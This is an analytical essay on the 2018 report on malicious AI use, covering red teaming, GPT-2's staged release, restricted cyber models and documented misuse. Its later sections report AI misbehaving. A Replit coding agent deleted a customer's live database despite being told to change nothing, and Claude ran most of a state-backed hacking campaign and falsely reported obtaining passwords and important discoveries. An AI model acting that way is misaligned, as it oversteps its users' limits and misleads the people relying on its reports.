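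The remaining evidence is mostly about what the report's authors did next. Jack Clark testified on deepfakes to the US House Intelligence Committee in June 2019. Miles Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on policy there until 2024, and Helen Toner sat on its board from 2021 to 2023. Clark and Dario Amodei left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, a rival developer that Amodei now runs. These authors could act on their own recommendations, but they might have acted the same way without writing them down. Clark, Amodei and Michael Page announced the report in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), where they backed red teaming and described pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing as potential solutions. They added that OpenAI had already spent two years working out its internal policies.

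The report's connection to changes at scientific conferences is weaker still. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring a statement on the broader impact of each paper, including its ethical aspects. The requirement fits the report's second recommendation, but it also covers much besides misuse, such as bias and environmental harm. The timing alone does not show that the organisers took the idea from the report.

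### Red teaming since 2018

Red teaming is arguably the report's most successful recommendation, since it has become common practice in AI. Brundage and colleagues meant exercises in which the attackers avoid lasting damage and a "blue team" may try to stop them. They thought red teaming was especially suited to AI-assisted hacking and to inputs designed to fool AI systems. Many of the dangers they discussed were hypothetical, and an exercise could show how much skill an attack took and how well it worked. They also asked who should run the exercises, who would have an incentive to, and how to share the lessons without teaching attackers.

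In "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020), Brundage, Avin and many co-authors returned to the subject and recommended that developers red-team their own systems and share their tools and best practices. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Governments now do related work. The UK's AI Security Institute identifies kinds of malicious use and the stages of a crime at which AI would help most, then tests whether AI systems can provide that help. It draws on specialists in national security and serious crime from across government, a group missing from the Oxford workshop's participant list.

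Brundage connects the 2018 report to the 2020 report and to OpenAI's work, since he was at OpenAI in both years, whereas AISI's testing merely came later. Red teaming might have been adopted in both cases without the Oxford workshop, because it was already standard in the military and in cybersecurity. The 2018 report may have hastened the spread of red teaming in AI, but it did not introduce the practice, since it mentions a contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference in which teams attacked and defended machine-learning systems.

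Brundage and colleagues asked whether red teams could find most of the serious flaws in an AI system, or whether there were too many ways to attack it. A model can pass a large red-team test and still fail often in use. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a red team makes 10,000 independent attempts to get harmful help from a model, and all of them fail. A model that gives harmful help in three of every 10,000 attempts, on average, would still pass this test about 5% of the time. If attackers then sent it a million requests a day, about 300 a day would succeed. This calculation understates the risk because it assumes that attackers try the same things as the red team. In practice they look for new methods, and when they find one that works they repeat it and tell others.

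This is a strong argument against treating a clean result as proof of safety, but a weaker one against red teaming itself, which the authors proposed as a way to find and fix flaws. Formal verification could in principle provide proof, but often only for parts of an AI system, because the whole may be too complex. Red teaming is also more useful when the developer can fix the flaws it reveals. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can continue testing after release and fix new flaws as they appear. If it has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can use to run the model, it cannot fix other people's copies.

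## GPT-2's staged release as a test of the openness proposals

On 14 February 2019, almost a year after the Oxford report, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. Trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, the model could continue almost any passage a user typed. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote several paragraphs about their discovery and introduced a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, but sometimes described fires burning under water.

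OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore released only the smallest of the model's four versions at first, along with a technical paper. It withheld the dataset and training code, and released the three larger versions over the next nine months.

| Release date in 2019 | Parameters | Parameters as first reported |
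|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 1.5 billion |

Parameters are a model's weights. OpenAI miscounted them for the three smaller versions and later corrected the figures, so 117 million and 124 million refer to the same model.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the move to a "staged release" in May as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By then OpenAI was trying, on a small scale, all three openness models from the 2018 report. It assessed risks before each publication, shared the larger versions with four research groups under legal agreements, and let some outsiders use a larger version only through an interface it controlled.

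### How far the report led to the decision

Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2018 report, were among the seven authors of the GPT-2 announcement. Rebecca Crootof, the lawyer who had attended the Oxford workshop, commented on a draft of the announcement.

The best evidence about their reasons comes from Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which drew on 42 interviews with 37 people, most of them AI researchers, conducted between 2019 and 2021. One interviewee, who had co-written the 2018 report and worked at OpenAI, said of publication norms that "talk is cheap" and that doing something about them is harder. This suggests that at least one co-author seems to have regarded GPT-2 as a chance to act on the report.

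OpenAI had also made its own commitment. Its Charter, a statement of principles that it published soon after the report in 2018, predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI quoted this clause when it announced GPT-2, so the Charter's influence is better documented than the report's. But the quotation doesn't establish where the idea of limiting publication came from. According to Shevlane, some OpenAI staff were already thinking about the dangers of open publication when the report appeared.

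*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final account of the staged release, does not list the 2018 report among its references. Outside OpenAI, the fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the GPT-2 announcement, quoted the report's recommendations while making a case for releasing the model.

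Shevlane also found causes that had little to do with the report. A senior OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, described sitting in an airport with a laptop, generating fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and being startled by how good the output had become. Colleagues who saw such samples grew more worried. Some had already urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that Google would soon publish similar work in the normal way, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

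Interviews can reveal motives that a company leaves out of its announcements, such as the worry about Google. But people asked a year or more later may remember their reasons as more orderly or principled than they were, and OpenAI's staff had a controversial decision to defend. The original announcement supports part of Cameron's story, since it named Brexit and Miley Cyrus as subjects that GPT-2 handled well. Interviews can't establish what OpenAI would have done without the Oxford report. I think the staff took a vocabulary and some options from the report, while the samples and the competition with Google determined the timing.

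### The replications

OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 only if other groups able to build such a model also held back. Many groups could build one because the methods were already public, the training text came from the open web, and Shevlane estimates that the computing cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that they could study defences against it. The project took about two months. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team did not release the largest version to the public, but published the training code and sent the model to researchers who emailed to ask for it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

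In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used some $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. Clark rang him and explained how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make highly advanced AI safe. Shlegeris said that the model would do little harm, but that releasing it would undermine an early attempt to make caution normal. Leahy changed his mind at once. His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so his decision mattered more as an example to others than as a way of preventing misuse.

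Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their model in August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. It was the first easily downloadable model with abilities close to those of the largest GPT-2. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan said that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style, such as that of a conspiracy forum.

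Google had a commercial reason to help. Its cloud service lent computing power to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted people to see large models running on its chips. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, by contrast, limited what they released, and the chip maker Nvidia published the code for an even larger model but not its weights. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

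Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed a malicious actor's access to a model like the largest GPT-2 by four to seven months. The Brown release came just over six months after GPT-2 was announced, and CTRL came after about seven. The four-month figure presumably allows for Grover, which a determined person could have obtained earlier.

Withholding the full model delayed access to it compared with publishing everything in February. Leahy said that the air of danger around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive, so the delay might have been longer if OpenAI had withheld the model more quietly. Refusing access also gave capable researchers a reason to get around the restriction. The Grover team and the Brown students had both originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and built their own models after failing to get adequate access.

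### What OpenAI learned about the risks

The delay was supposed to give OpenAI time to study smaller models before releasing larger ones. Staff watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly prompted by press coverage, but this talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical skill, and OpenAI found no clear evidence of anyone sharing malicious code.

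This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, though they had access only to the smaller models for most of the period. It is weak evidence about governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how credible readers found GPT-2's continuations of a real New York Times article. A person picked the best samples, as a propagandist might, and 72% of readers in one group judged them credible, against 83% for real articles. In later tests without that selection, text from the largest model was only slightly more credible than text from the model OpenAI had released in August, which was half the size. The last stage of the release therefore added less danger than the difference in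 size might suggest.

OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI thought that a working system would need 99.9% or more. If 10,000 of a million posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 posts by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones.

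OpenAI cited its findings to justify releasing the full model in November. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the existence of similar models had also contributed to the decision. CTRL had been available for about two months by then, and withholding GPT-2 longer would have given little protection.

### The dispute over withholding

Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers who could not study them would have no defense when adversaries built better ones. The University of Washington group had been offered a demonstration version of GPT-2 that did not let them change how the model chose its words. This was an obstacle to their work on detection, because detectors look for statistical traces that depend on how the words are chosen.

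OpenAI's results support only part of this argument. The Grover team had concluded that the best detector of machine-written text was the kind of model that wrote it. But OpenAI got better results by adapting RoBERTa, a language model not designed for writing, than by adapting a version of GPT-2 of similar size. A researcher training such a detector doesn't necessarily need GPT-2 itself, only samples of its text, which OpenAI had published for all four sizes in May. However, an attacker can retrain a model on new material to disguise its output. When OpenAI's staff did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of their simpler detectors fell from at least 83% to 76%. Outsiders needed access to the larger models to study such tricks on them.

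Not everybody necessarily needed full access. EFF, which had helped produce the 2018 report, asked OpenAI to give it to at least academic researchers, which would have been selective sharing with more recipients. OpenAI found sharing with even a few recipients laborious because each agreement took detailed negotiation, and each extra copy raised the risk of a leak.

EFF also objected that OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before researchers, and had offered a list of dangers instead of a proper risk assessment. It rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. OpenAI later partly addressed the complaint about dates by setting a schedule, but the rest of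 the objection stands.

Other researchers thought that withholding GPT-2 was futile. One professor told a reporter that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce it within a month or two, an estimate that proved slightly too short. Some also saw the decision as a bid for attention and pointed out that GPT-2 improved only slightly on earlier models by standard measures. Shevlane explains that this suspicion was hard to avoid because calling a model dangerously new also means claiming credit for a breakthrough. OpenAI was raising money at the time, which made its motives look worse. None of this shows that its staff were insincere, and several described their doubts to Shevlane frankly.

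OpenAI's staff gave GPT-2's danger as only part of the reason for the staged release. Cameron argued that progress would be rapid, and that researchers who had never practised caution would not be ready when they needed it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* made a similar argument, and answered the familiar comparison with Photoshop by noting that fake media had never been so easy to produce. Shlegeris made a version of the argument to Leahy that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous at all. I find this the best case for the decision, but if a company warns about a model that proves fairly harmless, people may take its next warning less seriously.

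There are some signs that norms shifted. In early 2020 Google withheld the weights of a chatbot, and Microsoft withheld the weights of a language model ten times the size of GPT-2. Cameron attributed this to concern about machine-written text, but Shevlane could not interview either team, and both companies also had commercial reasons to keep their models. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many company members, organised a dinner that ended without agreement on whether laboratories should check research for malicious uses before publishing it.

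### From GPT-3 to restricted cyber models

OpenAI changed its release method for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. From June 2020 it sold access to the model as an online service, a form of the central access licensing that the 2018 report had described. This let OpenAI vet developers, monitor their use and cut off those who broke its rules. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that the arrangement followed up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

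The restriction on GPT-3 held for much longer than the one on GPT-2. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, Shevlane knew of no freely available equivalent, mainly because such a large model was too expensive for students and most universities to train. OpenAI's service also let outside researchers test GPT-3 without having a copy of it, although they could not examine its inner workings. The service made money, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much OpenAI was motivated by safety and how much by commercial interest.

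Hosting a model protects it only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In 2026 developers began to apply tighter restrictions to models that were good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. In October it brought these organisations into a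 programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

OpenAI verifies users in a similar way. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, vetted defenders get fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets a more permissive model for work such as authorised attacks on their own systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* described an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI could not share models selectively on this scale in 2019, when it negotiated with each partner separately.

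Neither company's announcement mentions the 2018 report or GPT-2. Amodei runs Anthropic and could easily have brought the ideas there, but that is not evidence that he did. Both programmes also resemble long-standing practice in computer security, which the report had recommended as a model.

EFF's objection to the GPT-2 decision has less force here because maintainers can fix software flaws. Once users install a patch, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw, even with an equally capable model. A delay of a few months can therefore do lasting good, whereas GPT-2's delay mostly gave people time to get used to machine-written text.

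How long the delay lasts depends on competitors. The Decoder reported that by May, GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly matched Mythos on tests of cyberattack skills, though OpenAI restricted it too. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download and run them without vetting. As a hypothetical illustration, the best of them might trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months.

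That would be close to the delay OpenAI achieved with GPT-2, and far shorter than the one with GPT-3. On that assumption, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026. It could take longer, because Anthropic described the model as a leap beyond its predecessors. In a later update on Glasswing, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Organisations that have not patched their software by then will have gained little from the restriction.

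## The scenarios compared with events since 2018

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Enough have been documented since then to compare with their scenarios. The table covers nine of the report's listed attacks and its story of the robot assassin, and gives the status of each in February 2023, when the report's five-year horizon ended, and in December 2026. "None found" means only that no public record of a case turned up, so attacks that succeeded in secret would be missed.

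| Scenario | By February 2023 | By December 2026 | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes phishing messages tailored to each victim | Research demonstrations | Yes | High click rates in a trial; number of extra victims unknown |
| AI finds software flaws for attackers | Research demonstrations | Yes | Hard to separate from defenders' use |
| AI carries out most of a hack | None found | Yes | A handful of break-ins |
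| Commercial drones deliver explosives | Yes, with human pilots | Yes, some with automatic guidance | Deaths and damage, mostly without AI |
| Killer is far from the scene | Yes | Yes | One prominent death |
| Robots attack as a swarm | One report, of military use | Military use only | Unclear |
| Robot recognises and kills a chosen official | None found | None found | None |
| Fabricated video of a leader | Yes | Yes | Little in the best-known case |
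| Automated disinformation campaign | AI-made profile pictures | Yes, though people did much of the work | Usually small reach |
| State surveillance of dissidents | Yes, before the report | Yes | Mass detention |

Counting the scenarios marked "yes" would not measure how accurate the report's forecasts were. The report gives no probabilities, and it covers what would be technically plausible by early 2023, whether or not anyone had done it by then, so an attack in 2025 neither confirms nor refutes a forecast. The wording is also loose. In one scenario hackers use AI "autonomously or in concert with humans", which covers almost any hacker who uses AI. Anyone who starts from a scenario and searches eight years of news for something similar will usually find it.

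The report did cite one forecast with a date. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Even this forecast is hard to check because, as Brundage and colleagues noted, an investigator often can't tell whether AI, a person or simple automation produced a phishing email.

### Fraud and hacking

The report's argument about phishing depended on machines being able to write messages about as persuasive as a skilled person's. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with 101 participants, in which 12% of the people who received generic phishing emails clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for emails tailored by human experts, 54% for emails produced by AI alone, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. About 40% of the recipients of AI emails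 said personalisation had increased their trust in the message, compared with about 20% for the experts' emails.

With roughly 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the three higher rates is about 20 percentage points either way. The trial is good evidence that tailored AI messages beat generic ones, but it is too small to show whether AI is somewhat better or worse than an expert. It measured how well the messages got people to click, not how many passwords were stolen or how many more such messages criminals now send. The evidence on text messages is weaker still, since *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) describes a pilot with only 25 targets.

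The best available judgement is that AI has very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfake fraud. It comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote from evidence published before December 2025. Individual losses are easier to establish. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues, much as the 2018 scenario had suggested. Earlier, in 2019, the insurer Euler Hermes said that a British energy company had lost €220,000 to a caller who imitated its parent company's chief executive, but the insurer only inferred that software had produced the voice.

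Hackers have also begun to hand over much of their work to AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's model Claude in September 2025 against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes taking minutes to decide after the model had worked for hours. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

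The remaining 10 to 20% included decisions the operation could not continue without, so "80 to 90%" makes the attack sound more independent than it was. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. It could see only what the group did with Claude, and it published neither the victims' names nor the evidence for its attribution to China. It had some reason to present the episode as a major event, since it recommends Claude for defence against such attacks. But a company would gain little by inventing a story in which its product helps spies break into government agencies, so the core of the account is credible.

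Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels for it. That number depends partly on how hard Anthropic looked for misuse. It also leaves out anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, where no company monitors its use.

Software flaws allow a more systematic comparison, because public catalogues count both recorded flaws and those that attackers are known to exploit. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

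More recorded flaws could mean more attacks. If attackers always exploited a hypothetical 1% of them, a rise from 50,000 recorded flaws to 100,000 would double the exploited ones from 500 to 1,000. Whether the danger grows that much depends on what the catalogues count. Zero Day Clock, a public website, tracks both recorded and exploited flaws but does not divide one number by the other, because more organisations may now file records, which raises the number of recorded flaws without any change in attackers' behaviour. In the first eight months of 2026, it counted 57,883 new records and 674 flaws that catalogues newly listed as exploited.

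So far AI seems to have helped people find flaws more than exploit them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher drew this conclusion in July, when attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. However, defenders usually report the flaws they find while attackers keep theirs secret, so catalogues of known flaws are biased towards this conclusion. Defenders also have little time to respond. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), so an organisation that installs updates once a month would often be too late.

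### Drones and the robot assassin

The physical scenarios have come true mainly in forms that need little AI. Brundage and colleagues noted that Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with drones that people steered. In August 2018, six months after the report came out, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. Maduro was unhurt. People seem to have flown these drones too.

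The killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 comes closest to the story of the cleaning robot that kills a minister. Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi reported in The New York Times in 2021 that Israeli agents had used a remote-controlled gun, with software assisting the aim. As in the report's scenarios, the killer was far from the victim. But a trained sniper in another country decided when to fire, and the operation needed a state intelligence service, whereas the fictional assassin bought the robot with cash at a shop in Potsdam.

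Claims of greater autonomy rest on weaker evidence. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone capable of attacking without a link to its operator. Some news outlets reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although the panel had not established that the drone was acting autonomously or that it had killed anyone. New Scientist reported that year that Israel had used a drone swarm in Gaza, but outsiders don't know how autonomous the swarm was. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has picked.

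Attackers may have had little need for more autonomy. A human pilot is cheap and can cope with surroundings that would confuse a robot. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" warned that much of robotics had advanced more slowly than image recognition. It also predicted that physical attacks would outpace defences, because drones were spreading while defences remained expensive. The war in Ukraine supports the point about cost, since a missile can cost many times more than the drone it shoots down, but this gap comes more from cheap hardware than from AI.

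### Surveillance, forgery and propaganda

The scenario in which a police prediction system flags a man has the closest match in real events, which were already under way when the report came out. In February 2018, Human Rights Watch described how police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to collect data on residents and flag people as suspicious. According to official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training".

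The Chinese government called the documents fabricated. If they are authentic, they record a larger effect than any other case in the table, although AI's role is uncertain. Human Rights Watch later examined a police app connected to the system and found that some flags followed simple rules, such as whether a person was using a phone registered to someone else.

Forged videos and audio recordings of political leaders have also appeared, but their effects are harder to find. In March 2022 hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to surrender. Zelensky denied it the same day, and there is no sign that any soldiers obeyed. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Šimečka's party lost, but nobody has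 shown that the recording changed the result.

Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people at least as well as ordinary writers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement by about 21 percentage points, against 23 for real covert propaganda. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI moved opinions on policy by 9 points and people moved them by 8. But those participants had agreed to read the material. A propagandist must first get someone to look at it, which often costs more than producing it. By late 2025 AI companies had found little evidence that people widely shared AI-generated propaganda, and AI-generated material made up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

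One of two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 was more successful. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. However, much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. In the other campaign, Iranian operatives invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

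The Russians also used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). Such reports show what an operation was trying to do, but people writing to their bosses have a reason to exaggerate their success. The official denials are better evidence that someone noticed the claims, though not that anyone believed them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* can cover only campaigns the company caught, so more careful operatives may still be at work.

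### What the report left out

The scenarios leave out three harms of recent years. The most serious so far is sexual abuse with fabricated images. Brundage and colleagues gave deepfakes one paragraph. They treated adult deepfake videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and did not discuss the harm to the women whose faces appeared in them.

One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true rate could be higher, because victims may not know. Schools have also reported pupils making such images of classmates. Leaving this abuse out of the 2018 report was an oversight, since it fits the report's definition of malicious use and had already begun. It may have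 been easy to miss because a private person's humiliation does not fit neatly into the report's categories of digital, physical and political security.

The 2018 report mentions biological weapons only as an example of a dual-use problem from which AI researchers might learn. It gives no reason for leaving out AI's possible help in making them, and its scope does not clearly exclude the subject. One workshop participant came from an organisation devoted to reducing biological risks. The omission was easier to defend in 2018, when no language model could give useful laboratory advice. By 2025 a model had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

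A good score on such a test does not show that AI would enable someone to make a biological weapon. Early trials found that AI gave novices little or no advantage over an internet search. A later trial found that it helped substantially, but only on harmless tasks that stood in for the real ones. Novices would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. No public record shows a biological attack in which AI's help was decisive. The 2018 report therefore overlooked a serious possibility, whereas sexual deepfakes, which it also overlooked, were already causing harm.

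"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" excludes accidents, including harm that AI agents cause without anyone deliberately directing them, and refers readers to the separate literature on AI safety. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database with no attacker involved, although the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The exclusion was reasonable, but the boundary is harder to apply now that software acts for hours with little supervision. An investigator who finds damage done by an agent must ask whether somebody ordered it, and the agent's owner has a reason to deny having done so.

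### People and computers as targets

Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run, but predicted that people would probably be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. They expected defences to succeed where a solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited existing incentives. Large technology companies, for instance, want to keep their users safe and can protect millions of them with one spam filter.

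Much of the evidence on how well people detect AI-generated content supports the prediction. In studies cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and participants mistook AI for a person in 77% of short text conversations. Viewers recognised 10.7% of AI-generated videos without warning labels and only 21.6% with them. Deepfake detection software performs about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the usual tests.

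But someone can fail to recognise a fake without being manipulated by it. Evidence on propaganda suggests that mass persuasion is difficult even with convincing material. Organisations can also protect people who have been fooled, for example by requiring a second employee to confirm large payments through a separate channel. The prediction therefore looks stronger for fraud against individuals than for political influence.

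The outcome for computer security is less clear than the authors expected. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The same ability can help defenders repair programs or attackers break into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not settle which side gains more. It notes that hospitals or power companies need to know that a defensive tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers can tolerate tools that often fail.

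Brundage and colleagues were more accurate in warning that protection would be uneven. They expected governments and large companies to get good defences first, and worried about small businesses, poorer states and individuals. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations fits this pattern, although the fixes those organisations make also protect everyone who installs them.

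Attacks on software and attacks on people are also connected, because many break-ins begin with a message that deceives an employee. If AI does make software safer, attackers will have more reason to target the people who use it. In the phishing trial, more than half of the people who received tailored emails clicked on a link in them.
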